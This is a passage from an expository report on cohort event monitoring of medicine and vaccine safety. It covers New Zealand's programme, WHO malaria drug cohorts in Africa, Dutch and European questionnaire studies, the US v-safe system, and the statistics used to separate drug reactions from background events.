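By February 2009 the programme was monitoring only varenicline, a medicine that helps people stop smoking. Medsafe was still asking doctors to report events and to tell patients about the programme. It is unclear when the programme ended, or why. A shortage of money could explain the fall from nine products to one, but cohorts also close when they have enough patients, and a programme that picks only certain new medicines may have few to add. A later review, *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries*, describes a New Zealand system based on reports of suspected reactions, with a scheme called M2 monitoring that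 gathers more information on certain medicines.

### Depending on one public funder

Public funding meant the programme did not need a manufacturer to pay for each study, so it could choose medicines for safety reasons. It also gave staff a direct route to people who could act on the results. In 2003, for example, they showed the advisory committee that several events doctors had reported with clozapine were missing from the New Zealand product information. Medsafe then asked the manufacturers to add six of them. Novartis agreed to two and refused the other four. The committee accepted three of the refusals, but the programme had presented three deaths from pneumonia, and the committee told Medsafe to ask again about adding it.

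The programme's closeness to the ministry also made it vulnerable. The ministry funded it, and the ministry's regulator helped decide which medicines stayed on the list and edited the bulletin doctors used to find out what to report. When the ministry had doubts about the programme, the funding, the list and the bulletin all became uncertain at once, and nobody else could keep the work going.

Cohort studies are especially exposed to this risk because most of the useful information arrives late. If the money had run out in November 2003, the programme would have had a long list of celecoxib and rofecoxib users but no complete record of what had happened to four out of five of them. Relying on a single funder is less risky if the funder commits in advance to pay for each cohort until follow-up is complete.

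Another option is to make companies pay. In December 2004, after the withdrawal of rofecoxib, Medsafe recorded that the planned joint agency would probably be able to require manufacturers to run studies after launch as a condition of licensing. That would move the cost away from the health budget and bring New Zealand closer to the English arrangement.

After retiring from the University of Otago, Coulter volunteered with the World Health Organization to help African countries set up cohort event monitoring, including of malaria medicines, as the Otago Daily Times' *Still assessing medicine safety at 75* reported. He later gave training in Tanzania for a similar programme on HIV medicines.

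## How did the WHO build cohorts of malaria patients without prescription records?

David Coulter also drafted the World Health Organization's handbook on monitoring malaria medicines, which grew out of training courses in Zambia and Ghana in 2007. The WHO asked health workers to enrol people when they were treated and to question them again afterwards, because most countries with malaria had nothing similar to the pharmacy records that England and New Zealand used to build their cohorts. Dodoo, Fogg and colleagues explain in *A cohort-event monitoring study to describe the profile of adverse events* that outpatient records in Ghana were mostly on paper. Patients kept their own records and went to government clinics, private clinics or independent drug shops as they needed. Ghana had no national list of users, and no single doctor knew everything that had happened to a patient.

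The medicines were artemisinin-based combinations, which pair a fast-acting drug derived from artemisinin with a longer-acting partner. Malaria parasites had become resistant to older drugs such as chloroquine, so governments introduced the combinations quickly. *Anti-malarial drug safety information obtained through routine monitoring in a rural district* (Brasseur, Vaillant and Olliaro, 2012) reports that public programmes obtained 181 million courses in 2010 alone. The combinations had been effective and generally safe in trials, but the African trials had concentrated on young children, so much less was known about adults, older children and babies under six months.

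Voluntary reports supplied little of the missing data. Senegal set up a reporting scheme across its public health services, but *Safety monitoring of artemisinin combination therapy through a national pharmacovigilance system* (Thiam, Ndiaye and colleagues, 2013) had data on only 123 patients from three years of reports.

### Enrolling patients at the clinic

Under the WHO procedure, a national drug-safety centre appoints a full-time coordinator, runs a pilot and decides where to enrol patients. It can use every clinic in the malaria programme, or a smaller set of "sentinel" sites that represent the country. Staff enrol only patients they see at the start of treatment, and continue until the cohort is large enough.

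Before treatment, the health worker fills in side A of a two-sided form. It covers the patient's details, other illnesses, medicines taken in the past two weeks, and any health events in the past seven days, which serve as a comparison for the week after treatment. The clinic sends side A to the national centre without waiting for the other side, so the centre can see which patients have not come back.

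The patient returns after seven days, ideally to the same health worker, who uses side B to record anything new or worse since treatment began. If the patient doesn't come, support staff visit the home within another week and refer anyone with a new or worsening problem to the clinic. The WHO suggests paying travel costs or giving out treated mosquito nets to encourage people to return. Several of the studies described below supplemented or replaced these visits with telephone calls.

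A week is long enough to catch most reactions to a three-day course of tablets, but some, such as liver damage, can appear later. Health workers report late events on voluntary reporting forms stamped "CEM", and the centre adds them to the patient's record.

Pregnancy requires much longer follow-up. When the WHO wrote the handbook, it advised against artemisinin drugs in the first three months of pregnancy, but a woman might take them before she knew she was pregnant. The WHO therefore asked staff to contact every woman aged 14 to 50 four or five months after treatment, find out whether she had been pregnant at the time, and follow any pregnancy to its outcome. A cohort of 10,000 could require thousands of extra contacts.

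The WHO chose 10,000 patients because a cohort of that size has at least a 95% chance of including a case of a reaction that affects one patient in 3,000. But it notes that staff usually need three cases to assess a problem properly. The chance of three or more cases is only about 65% for a reaction that rare, and reaches 95% for reactions that affect about one patient in 1,600.

### Deciding whether the medicine was responsible

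At the national centre, a clinically trained reviewer gives each event a standard name. An entry such as "stomach upset" is too vague, because it could mean nausea, diarrhoea or several other things. The centre has to build its own dictionary of events, since the existing ones list suspected drug reactions and have no terms for many ordinary illnesses. The dictionary's codes group related events, so a reviewer looking into heart failure also sees reports of breathlessness and swollen ankles. The reviewer reads the sorted list at least once a month to look for patterns.

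The reviewer also judges how closely each event is linked to the medicine, using six categories. "Certain" normally requires that the event went away when the patient stopped the medicine and came back when they took it again. "Probable" requires recovery after stopping and no other likely cause. "Possible" means that the timing fits but something else could explain the event. The remaining categories are "unlikely", "unclassified" (for reports that await more information) and "unassessable". One very good "certain" report or three "probable" ones may be enough for a signal. "Possible" reports usually count only as supporting evidence.

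These rules don't help much with the most common complaints. Weakness, headache and vomiting are symptoms of malaria as well as side effects of the drugs, so a reviewer can rarely rate a link to the drug above "possible". Researchers have to compare groups of patients to detect an increase in these complaints.

### Finding the patients again

Dodoo and colleagues began their study before the handbook came out. Between April and November 2006, they enrolled 2,831 patients at the pharmacies of 24 clinics and hospitals in and around Accra, Ghana's capital. Research assistants followed up with the patients within a week, mostly by telephone. Patients could also call or text the team, and a card entitled them to free care at one clinic for 28 days.

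The team reached 2,092 patients, or 74%. Some patients had given the number of a friend or neighbour, who wasn't always there when the assistants called. The patients they reached were similar to the whole group in age and sex, but patients without a telephone may have been poorer or less educated, and may have had different treatment.

In Côte d'Ivoire, by contrast, researchers relied on home visits. For *Safety of a fixed-dose combination of artesunate and amodiaquine* (2017), Assi, Aba and colleagues trained 70 community health workers and gave them bicycles to visit patients 3 to 10 days after treatment. They enrolled 12,198 patients with 15,228 episodes of malaria and lost track of only 36 episodes, partly because they had excluded many patients they did not expect to be able to follow up. The researchers extended the study from two years to three, and from four health centres to seven,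 because of slow enrolment and a civil war.

The share of patients who reported an event varied widely between studies:

| Study | Number followed | Method of follow-up | Share with an event after treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accra, Ghana, 2006 | 2,092 patients | Mostly telephone, within 7 days | 29% |
| Rural Senegal, 2001–2009 | 3,708 patients | Clinic visits up to day 28 | 12% |
| Côte d'Ivoire, 2010–2013 | 15,161 episodes | Home visit after 3–10 days | 13% |
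| Burkina Faso, Ghana, Mozambique and Tanzania, 2013–2014 | 10,925 patients | Telephone or visit, around days 5 and 28 | 5% |

Differences between the drugs are unlikely to explain the whole range. *Prospective observational study to evaluate the clinical safety* (Baiden, Oduro and colleagues, 2015) used one drug and one protocol in four countries, yet the rate ranged from 46 to 134 events per 1,000 patients depending on the site. Local illnesses and the way staff asked their questions probably affect the results a good deal, so ranking malaria drugs by rates from separate cohorts would be a mistake.

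### What a heavy workload did to the records

In the Senegal study, Brasseur and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary clinics could do this work themselves. Nurses at five rural health facilities collected the data alongside their normal duties and enrolled as many patients as they could. All the patients had confirmed malaria and took artesunate with amodiaquine.

The nurses recorded symptoms before treatment as well as after it, which the team in Accra had not done. Patients had 1,144 events after treatment, and 688 remained when the researchers excluded symptoms that had been present beforehand and had not become worse. About 40% of the events that might have looked like side effects had therefore started before the first tablet.

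The records became less reliable when the clinics were busy. The nurses enrolled 99% of eligible patients in 2001, but as testing and treatment expanded, the share fell as low as 4% in some later years. They also recorded pre-treatment symptoms for more than 90% of patients in 2001, but for fewer than 2% in 2003, although every patient had malaria. The 925 patients enrolled in 2003 were a quarter of the cohort. If a nurse doesn't record a headache that the patient already had, it looks new a few days later, so more than 40% of the events may have been present before treatment.

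The researchers had no budget for quality control. The records improved again after 2007, when there were fewer malaria cases and the patients were older and easier to interview. The researchers found this reassuring, but a safety system that works well only when clinics have few patients would be least reliable during a large rollout, when it is most needed.

### Comparing drugs and groups of patients

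Nigeria's pilot compared two drugs. *Safety of artemisinin-based combination therapies in Nigeria* (2013) describes 3,010 patients at six public facilities, where staff prescribed artesunate–amodiaquine and artemether–lumefantrine alternately and reviewed patients on days 3 and 7. Weakness affected 36.6% of patients on artesunate–amodiaquine and 25.0% of those on artemether–lumefantrine, while dizziness affected 17.2% and 11.9% respectively.

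Patients in both groups were being treated for malaria and had the same reviews, so the difference between the groups is better evidence of a drug effect than either group's figure alone. It is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give, because staff who know which drug comes next can influence who gets it. Alternating the drugs also made the study less realistic than a purely observational one, since health workers no longer chose the treatment as they normally would.

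Nigeria then extended the programme to 18 facilities. *Intensive Monitoring Studies for Assessing Medicines* reports 10,259 patients in the extended programme. *Cohort event monitoring of patients treated for uncomplicated malaria* (2016) covers community pharmacies as well as hospitals, which is useful because many people get malaria medicines without going to a clinic.

Bassi, Osakwe and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of comorbidity on adverse drug reaction profile*, used the larger cohort to compare 979 patients who had another condition, such as high blood pressure or HIV, with 999 who did not. Of those with another condition, 19.6% had suspected reactions, compared with 7.6% of the others. The patients with other conditions were also older, averaging 38 years old rather than 24, but after adjustment for age and other factors their odds of a reaction were still 2.3 times as high. This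 doesn't prove that malaria drugs are more dangerous for them, because their other illnesses and medicines can also cause weakness and dizziness.

Even a large cohort can include few people from a particular group. Researchers in the Nigerian study looked for every patient with another condition among more than 10,000 people and found only 102 with HIV, so even a reaction that affected one HIV patient in 100 might not have appeared.

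In Tanzania, researchers followed 8,040 patients on artemether–lumefantrine for about a week each. They found no major safety concerns, and most of the events they recorded were already known.

### A harm that patients could not report

The four-country study looked for a side effect of dihydroartemisinin–piperaquine that patients would not notice. The drug can lengthen the QT interval, the time the heart takes to contract and recover electrically with each beat. A very long interval can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. When the European Medicines Agency approved the drug in 2011, it considered the evidence on this risk insufficient and asked for a safety study after launch.

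Baiden and colleagues treated 10,925 patients at 41 health facilities in ten months. They recorded 797 events in 566 patients. Six patients died, and the investigators judged the deaths unrelated to the drug or unlikely to have been caused by it.

In a smaller group of 1,002 patients, staff also recorded ECGs before treatment, just before and after the third and final dose, and on day 7. A few hours after the final dose, three patients had a QT interval above 500 milliseconds, which doctors regard as risky. All three had dropped below that level by day 7. Two other patients went above 500 milliseconds only on day 7, which the researchers thought might be due to a faster heart rate or the time of day.

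None of the five had symptoms, so a questionnaire would have missed them. No dangerous heart rhythms occurred among the 10,925 patients, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a rare risk. The researchers had also excluded the people probably at highest risk, those with known rhythm problems and those on other drugs that lengthen the interval.

### What patients were really given

These studies also showed how health workers used the drugs. In Accra, about 90% of the patients the team followed up had been diagnosed with malaria without a parasite test, and 30.5% had also received antibiotics. Roughly 900 of the 2,092 patients were on a single malaria drug, although Ghana had made a combination its first-choice treatment in January 2005. In Côte d'Ivoire, laboratory staff found parasites in only 76.5% of the blood samples they could read.

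Side effects are harder to identify when patients have other illnesses or take other drugs. If someone has a viral infection and takes a malaria drug and an antibiotic, a rash the next day could come from any of the three. Excluding such patients would give clearer results, but it would remove many of the people who take these drugs in practice.

For several years, clinics in Senegal used packs that held separate artesunate and amodiaquine tablets, usually dosed by the patient's age. Brasseur and colleagues found that only 50% of the patients they assessed on this product got a correct dose of artesunate, and 42% a correct dose of amodiaquine. Most of the others got too much. With the other two forms of the treatment, more than 80% of patients got the right dose of each drug.

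Patients who received too high a dose had more than twice the odds of a new or worse symptom, although the difference was statistically significant only for 2003 to 2007. Health authorities could reduce that harm by changing the packaging, without withdrawing the medicine. Senegal later switched to tablets that contain both drugs in fixed amounts. The researchers could detect the problem because nurses had recorded each patient's dose and, in most cases, weight.

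### Late and over budget

Suku, Sabblah and colleagues surveyed the six national centres they identified as having run these programmes (*Experiences and Lessons From Implementing Cohort Event Monitoring Programmes for Antimalarials*, 2015). The centres in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe replied. These four had run six programmes between them, all of which took longer than planned and went over budget by 11.1% to 63.2%.

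Enrolment and data entry took longer than the centres expected, and all four centres had trouble managing the data. A cohort of 10,000 patients produces 20,000 sides of forms, and staff have to type in the details, choose a standard term for each event and check for duplicate patients. The handbook also warns that asking for more information yields less of it. When the WHO wrote the handbook, no suitable database was readily available, though one was in development.

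The centres also reported that the work had improved drug safety skills at the centres and in the clinics, and that health workers were generally willing to take part. These are the centres' opinions of their own programmes, and the two centres that did not reply may have had worse experiences. Suku and colleagues recommended reducing the workload and making the method part of routine care. Experience in Senegal suggests that making it routine will not be enough if nurses have no extra time for it.

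Dodoo and colleagues estimated that starting a study in Africa would cost US$75,000 to US$100,000, including a vehicle, equipment, staff and care for patients with adverse events. For a cohort the size of theirs, that would be about $26 to $35 per patient. Later studies could cost less by reusing the vehicle and equipment. The estimate excludes routine laboratory tests, which can reveal liver damage or a low white-cell count before the patient feels ill. The largest overrun in the survey would have raised a $100,000 budget to about $163,000.

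### Other medicines and vaccines

The WHO later published similar handbooks for HIV medicines (2009) and tuberculosis medicines (2012). People take tuberculosis drugs for months and HIV drugs for life, so a single visit after seven days would miss most of the period in which harm could occur. But these patients have to come back regularly for more medicine, so staff can question them repeatedly.

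Researchers have also used the method for vaccines, including those against COVID-19. In Sri Lanka, researchers followed 3,041 children for about six weeks. The children had received a vaccine against Japanese encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain, at nine months of age, and the researchers concluded that it was relatively safe. Vaccine cohorts avoid one of the main difficulties of the malaria studies, because most people are well when they are vaccinated. If a child develops a fever the next day, there is usually no existing illness to explain it, although the child may have caught an unrelated infection.

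## Can users be enrolled and questioned directly?

The malaria programmes needed staff to telephone, visit or examine every patient again. Where most people have an email address or a smartphone, researchers can send questions directly to users, without a doctor or nurse. Patients or their carers supplied the event information in 39% of the studies in *Intensive Monitoring Studies for Assessing Medicines*.

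### Web questionnaires in the Netherlands

Lareb, the Dutch centre that collects voluntary reports, introduced a web-based system called Lareb Intensive Monitoring in 2006. Participating pharmacies get a signal when they dispense a monitored medicine to someone for the first time. They give the patient information about the study, and interested patients register online. Lareb then emails them questionnaires at set times, so the pharmacy has little to do after the invitation.

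The questionnaires ask how patients use the medicine and whether they have had any possible adverse reactions. They are narrower than the green form used in England, because patients report an event only if they suspect the medicine caused it.

*Intensive monitoring of duloxetine* (Härmark, van Puijenbroek and van Grootheest, 2012) describes how this worked for a drug for depression and nerve pain. Between November 2006 and April 2008, 398 new users registered. Lareb sent them questionnaires 2 weeks, 6 weeks, 3 months and 6 months after they started the drug, and reminded those who had not answered after five days. Of the 398 users, 303 (76%) completed at least one questionnaire.

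The 398 participants were only 3.5% of the people who received a first prescription for duloxetine in that period, which implies about 11,400 new users. Many of the others may never have been invited, because only some pharmacies took part. Lareb had no information on how the non-participants fared.

Low participation is less of a problem if patients' decisions to join are unrelated to side effects. Patients who get an invitation with their first box of tablets haven't had a reaction yet, so a reaction can't be their reason for joining unless they wait a few days to register. Participants can still differ from non-participants in other ways. In one Lareb study, they were younger and took slightly fewer other medicines.

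Of the 303 patients who answered, 239 (79%) reported at least one reaction, most often nausea. Härmark and colleagues thought this was surprisingly high. Patients who had a reaction may have been more inclined to fill in the questionnaire. Channelling may also have raised the percentage, because about 40% of those who answered a question about earlier treatment had already tried another drug for the same condition, and some may have switched because of side effects.

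The study produced three signals, and the one with the most evidence was urinary problems. The official product information listed most such problems as uncommon, affecting 0.1% to 1% of users, but 17 of the 303 patients (5.6%) had difficulty urinating or needed to urinate more often. Eleven of the 17 were men, although men made up only about 30% of the cohort. For a true rate of 1% to produce this result, people with urinary problems would have to have been nearly six times as likely as others to join and answer. That much bias is possible but seems unlikely for a complaint that starts after enrolment.

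The other two signals came from two patients each. Two women in their forties stopped menstruating, and two people felt something like electric shocks in the head. Lareb had also received three voluntary reports of the shocks, which patients report to the centre more often than health professionals do. A doctor may leave out a sensation that a patient describes if it doesn't sound like a side effect.

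Similar antidepressants can also cause these shocks, usually when people stop taking them. Lareb sent no more questionnaires to patients once they had stopped taking duloxetine, so it could easily have missed withdrawal effects.

Härmark, Lie-Kwie and colleagues (2013) noted in *Patients' motives for participating in active post-marketing surveillance* that little was known about why patients agree to take part.

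### COVID-19 vaccines in Europe

In 2021 the European Medicines Agency set up a much larger study of people who had received COVID-19 vaccines. Lareb adapted its web app for several other countries, and the University Medical Center Utrecht built a second one. Germany and Croatia used their own systems. *Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccines in Persons with Prior SARS-CoV-2 Infection* reports that organisers advertised the study through flyers, posters, websites, social networks and vaccination centres. People then had to register themselves.

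Participants first answered questions about their health, their other medicines and the brand of vaccine. In most countries they then received six questionnaires over six months. Each listed common reactions, such as a sore arm, fever and headache, and left space for others. Trained staff coded the free-text answers and decided which reactions were serious.

Luxi, Riefolo and colleagues (2023), in *Final Study Report for Cohort Event Monitoring (WP1, WP2, WP5)*, reported on 642,632 people in 13 countries who joined at their first vaccination and completed at least one follow-up questionnaire. The numbers varied enormously between countries, as these examples show:

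| Country | Start of recruitment | Participants at first vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 27 December 2020 | 612,078 |
| Netherlands | 1 February 2021 | 27,648 |
| Croatia | 15 February 2021 | 368 |
| Italy | 9 June 2021 | 891 |
| France | 14 June 2021 | 1,181 |
| United Kingdom | 23 June 2021 | 228 |
| Belgium | 13 July 2021 | 38 |

Spain, which joined later, contributed 23 people and Portugal 10. Luxi and colleagues attributed the gap to early government support, which let some countries start before most people had been to a vaccination centre. Croatia's low total suggests that an early start was not enough. Britain's total may be low because its regulator ran a separate scheme, the Yellow Card Vaccine Monitor, which *Implementation and Results of Active Vaccine Safety Monitoring During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2025) describes.

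Germany supplied 95% of the participants, so the combined rates are mostly German. Overall, 77% of participants reported at least one reaction and 0.49% reported a serious one. The German data included only participants' own judgments of seriousness, which Luxi and colleagues thought might have inflated the rate of serious reactions. *Frequency and timing of adverse reactions to COVID-19 vaccines* (2024) supports that suspicion. It covers 29,837 people in nine countries, not including Germany, and reports a similar rate for any reaction (74%) but only 0.24% for serious ones.

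Differences between the apps may have affected some results even more. In the combined data, 0.6% of people had inflammation at the injection site after their first vaccinations. Among participants with allergies, none of whom came from the German app, the figure was 17.1% after the first dose. Allergies are unlikely to explain a gap that large. The German questionnaire probably asked about inflammation differently or didn't list it.

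Even this large study had few people in some of the groups that vaccine trials had left out. The researchers analysed these groups without German data and had only 175 pregnant women and 26 breastfeeding women at the first dose.

### Who joined and who dropped out

A voluntary study can reach only a small share of vaccinated people. *Cohort event monitoring of safety of COVID-19 vaccines* (Luxi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) reported that 1,229 people in Italy enrolled at their first dose, while the country gave 22.4 million first doses, or about one participant for every 18,000. About 30 organisations helped with recruitment, and many vaccination centres had staff to help people register.

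The late start also limited who could join. Italy began vaccinating in December 2020 and gave priority to people with weakened immune systems. Many of them had already had their first dose by the time the study opened in June, and only 20 joined at that stage and answered a follow-up questionnaire.

People could register up to 48 hours after vaccination. In the nine-country analysis, half of the reactions to a first dose began within 14 hours, so many people would have known whether they felt ill before they decided to join. Luxi and colleagues acknowledged that late registration could have attracted people with reactions. This problem is less likely with Lareb's pharmacy invitations because patients receive them before their first dose.

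More than 70% of participants in groups of special interest, such as pregnant women and people with allergies, completed the first follow-up questionnaire, compared with about 65% of other participants. People may be more willing to continue if they think the results matter for someone like them. The Italian researchers also suspected that people who felt fine were more likely to drop out. Because they calculated rates only from people who answered the first follow-up questionnaire, such dropout would make reactions look more common than they were.

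*Frequency and timing of adverse reactions to COVID-19 vaccines* reports a test showing that drop-out had a limited effect on the rates. This is reassuring about people who enrolled and then stopped answering, but little can be inferred from it about the far larger number who never enrolled, because the researchers had no answers from them.

### When reactions began

Regular questionnaires should give more accurate dates than voluntary reports, because people don't have to remember as far back. Someone who reports a rash three months after a vaccination may no longer know whether it began on day 10 or day 20. Researchers call such errors recall bias.

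Scholl, van Hunsel and van Puijenbroek (2025), in *Timing Matters*, looked for this bias by comparing 160,613 voluntary reports on COVID-19 vaccines with 19,979 reports from a cohort. They found no difference in timing for reactions that began soon after vaccination. For slower reactions, the voluntary reports gave shorter delays than the cohort reports, and the difference grew with the delay.

The researchers concluded that recall bias may be greater in voluntary reports of slow reactions. Another possible reason is that people are more likely to suspect a vaccine, and report the illness, when it begins soon after the injection. Voluntary reports seem adequate for timing a sore arm or a fever. Cohorts are more useful for complaints that take weeks to appear, if people are still answering by then.

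The Dutch part of the European study, which had more than 27,000 participants, was most useful for learning about common reactions that people can describe themselves and may never mention to a doctor, according to van Hunsel and Kant's *A national pharmacovigilance centre perspective on pandemic preparedness* (2025). The cohort showed how often these reactions occurred, how long they lasted and how much they bothered people. Most went away within a few days, though Lareb's *Multi-national European cohort event monitoring studies on COVID-19 vaccines* (2024) notes that some, such as fatigue, could last much longer.

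The work took a lot of staff time, mainly because trained people had to assess every serious reaction. The final report on the European study suggests that this workload may restrict such studies to emergencies.

### Text messages in the United States

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched v-safe in December 2020, the day before COVID-19 vaccines became available to the public. People registered on a smartphone after vaccination and received text messages with links to short surveys, daily at first and then less often.

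The early surveys covered pain or swelling at the injection site and general symptoms such as fever, tiredness and vomiting. *Reactogenicity of Simultaneous COVID-19 mRNA Booster and Influenza Vaccination in the US* explains that participants rated their own symptoms as mild, moderate or severe. They also reported whether they had been unable to work or do their normal activities, and whether they had needed medical care. Shimabukuro (2023) said in *v-safe after vaccination health checker* that staff telephoned everyone who reported getting medical care.

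By April 2023, 10.1 million people had taken part and completed 151 million surveys, an average of 15 each. Of these participants, 9.3 million had joined in the first year. Interest in joining fell sharply after that, even though vaccination continued.

Rosenblum, Gee and colleagues (2022) analysed the first six months of the US programme. The share of participants who said they had been unable to work or do normal activities, or had sought medical care, was 11.9% after the first dose and 32.1% after the second. Fewer than 1% said they had sought care after either dose. Few trials could measure a vaccine's everyday effects on millions of people within months, and voluntary reports could not have provided these percentages.

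KFF Health News noted two weaknesses: people had to opt in, and there was no control group to show how many would have felt ill anyway.

Opting in can be selective, as a similar system at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care provider, showed. Kaiser knew which of its Southern California patients had been vaccinated and invited them by flyer, text message, email or its online patient service. According to *A Texting- and Internet-Based Self-Reporting System for Enhanced Vaccine Safety Surveillance*, only 8% of 2.09 million patients agreed and completed a survey within 35 days. The rate was 12.1% for people in their sixties but 0.9% for children aged 12 to 17, whose parents had to answer for them.

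The number of questions in the first message may also affect the response rate. Researchers who sent text messages about vaccinated children got replies for 28%, while comparable studies reported 70% to 90%. *SMS-Based Active Surveillance of Adverse Events following Immunization in Children* attributes much of the gap to differences in method. The researchers who got 28% asked for everything in a single contact. The other studies usually asked first whether anything had happened, counted any reply as a response, and sent a longer questionnaire only to people who said yes.

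V-safe still exists in a newer form. CDC's *About V-safe*, updated in June 2026, describes check-ins that usually take less than two minutes and cover vaccines against COVID-19 and RSV, a virus that infects the lungs. The CDC asks people how they feel even if they have no side effects or don't know the cause, which is closer to event monitoring than Lareb's questions about suspected reactions. But people can join up to six weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination, by which time they know whether they have been ill.

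The CDC also used v-safe to find people for more detailed research. Staff contacted participants who said they were pregnant and invited the eligible ones to join a registry. *Risk of perinatal death and preterm birth among an observational cohort* (2026) reports that staff interviewed these women up to five times during and after pregnancy. Some also agreed to answer questions about their child's health at least 15 months after the pregnancy ended. *Neonatal and Infant Health Outcomes Following Maternal COVID-19 Vaccination* (2026) calls the registry a convenience sample, meaning it consists of people who were easy to reach and willing to take part. A cheap text-message survey can lead to much better follow-up, but any bias in who joined the survey carries over to the later study.

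### The herbal products that nobody could follow

Researchers in New Zealand tried to follow people who bought herbal and other natural health products by asking pharmacy staff to invite them at the till. These buyers usually have no prescription, so the researchers could not find them through the English method or New Zealand's own programme for medicines.

Their first study, from October 2015 to January 2016, was about ginkgo, a herbal remedy. They invited 213 pharmacies in the Auckland area, and three agreed. Staff were supposed to record each sale and give the buyer a card inviting them to answer online questionnaires, but no buyers took part.

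In May 2016 the researchers tried a simpler version in a chain of pharmacies. For two weeks, staff only had to give a card to everyone who bought a natural health product. Eighteen pharmacies and four buyers took part.

The researchers concluded that studies of this kind were not feasible at the time because both pharmacies and buyers were difficult to recruit. Pharmacists who had taken part suggested simpler procedures. The researchers called for an easier way to record purchases and for other ways to reach buyers.

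The second study removed some of the work for pharmacies but still recruited almost no buyers, so paperwork can't have been the only problem. Buyers had to keep the card, go online later and answer questions about a herbal product that many probably considered harmless. Some may also have used it for years or bought it for someone else. People who had just received a new vaccine in a pandemic had a much stronger reason to report how they felt, and many could register while still at the vaccination centre.

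Lareb had a better starting point because its pharmacies could see when a patient received a medicine for the first time. They invited patients when they were most likely to wonder about side effects, and the invitation took the pharmacy little work. Even so, Lareb enrolled only a few hundred duloxetine users in 18 months. Inviting people at first use, asking little of those who pass on the invitation and giving users a reason to answer can make a study possible, but don't guarantee a large or typical group of participants.

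### Harms that users cannot report

Researchers can't calculate a death rate from questionnaires alone, because they don't know how many of the participants who stopped answering have died. The duloxetine study recorded one death, of a 54-year-old man, because his wife reported it. If she hadn't, he would have looked like any other participant who had stopped answering.

Serious illness causes a similar problem. The Italian researchers noted that people hospitalised with a severe reaction may have been unable to answer, which would make such reactions look rarer than they were. The same could happen with an antidepressant if patients whose depression gets much worse stop opening their email. Relatives can answer for some people, and v-safe allows carers to do so, but they have to know about the study and think to reply.

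Users also can't report harms they don't notice, such as early liver damage or the long QT intervals in the malaria study. Asking more often or getting more people to reply would not reveal either problem.

Researchers can fill some of these gaps by linking participants to medical and death records, as New Zealand's programme did for prescription medicines. Kaiser could link its text-message surveys to patients' medical records. Van Hunsel and Kant reported that nobody in the Netherlands could link vaccination data to health care data quickly during the pandemic, which delayed the investigation of possible harms.

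## How is a drug's effect told apart from events that would have happened anyway?

A cohort study records many events that happen to people after they start a medicine, and most of these events would have happened without it. Researchers have to work out which events the medicine made more common. The simplest case is an event that nobody in the cohort had.

### What zero cases can rule out

Suppose researchers follow n people and none of them develops liver failure. If each person's risk is p, the chance that all n people escape is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest risk that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, the researchers set this chance at 5% and solve for p:

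(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 10,000 people take a drug and none has the event, the 95% upper limit on the risk is 3/10,000, or about one in 3,300.

The rule assumes that researchers hear about every case. If doctors tend not to return forms on the patients who did worst, cases may have occurred even though none were reported. The limit also applies only to the monitoring period, so following ten thousand people for six months doesn't show what the risk is in the second year.

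### Seeing a case and recognising a cause

A cohort of 10,000 users will probably include at least one case of a reaction that affects one in 3,000. The more often the same event occurs without the drug, the harder it is to recognise that case as a reaction.

Aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow, is rare and often caused by drugs, so a single report is worth investigating. From the mid-1990s, DSRU staff coding the green forms checked them against the Yellow Card scheme's list of serious events and immediately passed any match to a researcher.

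Heart attacks caused by a drug are much harder to detect. Suppose that, on average, 50 people in a cohort of 10,000 would have one within a year without the drug, and the drug causes one more for every 3,000 users. The researchers should then expect about 53. But even without the drug, the total would usually fall anywhere from 36 to 64 by chance, so 53 would not stand out. The drug would have to cause about 14 extra heart attacks, or one per 700 users, to raise the expected total to the edge of that range. This comparison also requires knowing how many heart attacks to expect without the drug, which researchers usually don't know for the first people to take a new drug.

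### Comparing the first month with later months

The DSRU got around this problem by taking the expected number of events from the same patients at a later date. Many drug reactions begin soon after treatment starts, whereas unrelated illnesses should continue at roughly the same rate. An event that is much more common in the first month than afterwards may therefore be a reaction to the drug.

To make the comparison, researchers calculate an incidence density, the number of events divided by the total time patients spent taking the drug. They divide by time rather than by the number of patients because the later period is longer and some patients stop early. A patient who takes the drug for two weeks contributes half a patient-month.

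In an invented example, patients have 60 episodes of dizziness in 9,800 patient-months during the first month, and 100 episodes in 42,000 patient-months over the next five months.

First month: 60/9,800 = 6.1 per 1,000 patient-months

Months two to six: 100/42,000 = 2.4 per 1,000 patient-months

Difference: 3.7 per 1,000 patient-months

The 95% interval for the difference is 3.7 ± 1.96 × 1,000 × √(60/9,800² + 100/42,000²), or 2.1 to 5.4. Zero is well outside the interval, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. At the later rate, the first month would have had about 37 fewer episodes.

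Researchers make this comparison for many events, so some can look worse in the first month by chance. The DSRU's dictionary has more than 1,000 terms, and if all of them were common enough to test, 95% intervals would produce about 25 such false alarms. The unit therefore used 99% intervals in a study of enalapril, a blood-pressure drug. Later it adopted a rule of thumb that an event deserved attention if it affected at least one patient per 1,000 in the first month and was at least three times as frequent then as in later months, though it sometimes accepted a ratio of 2.5. The dizziness in the example, with a ratio of 2.6, would meet only the looser threshold.

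The ratio and a strict statistical test, used together on 24 of the DSRU's cohorts, flagged 389 events. Of these, 193 were side effects listed in the 1996 edition of the *British National Formulary*, a standard reference book for prescribers. Forty-six of the 193 were not in the edition available when the DSRU monitored the drug, which suggests the comparison can pick up reactions before most doctors know about them. It caught every listed side effect that occurred in more than four patients per 1,000 in the first month, but missed many rarer ones.

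### What the timing test misses and what it wrongly flags

The comparison cannot detect a harm that occurs at a steady rate. If two patients per 1,000 would have a heart attack each month anyway, and the drug adds two more every month, it has doubled the risk. But the rate is four per 1,000 throughout, so the difference between periods is zero.

Slow harms such as practolol's are also hard to detect. They may make the event rate higher in later months than in the first, which researchers could look for, but only if the harm appears before monitoring ends. In the 24 cohorts, every listed side effect that affected more than 1.8% of patients within six months was more frequent in the first month than later. Late harms may still be more common than this suggests, because doctors find early reactions more easily, so a list of known side effects will contain few late ones.

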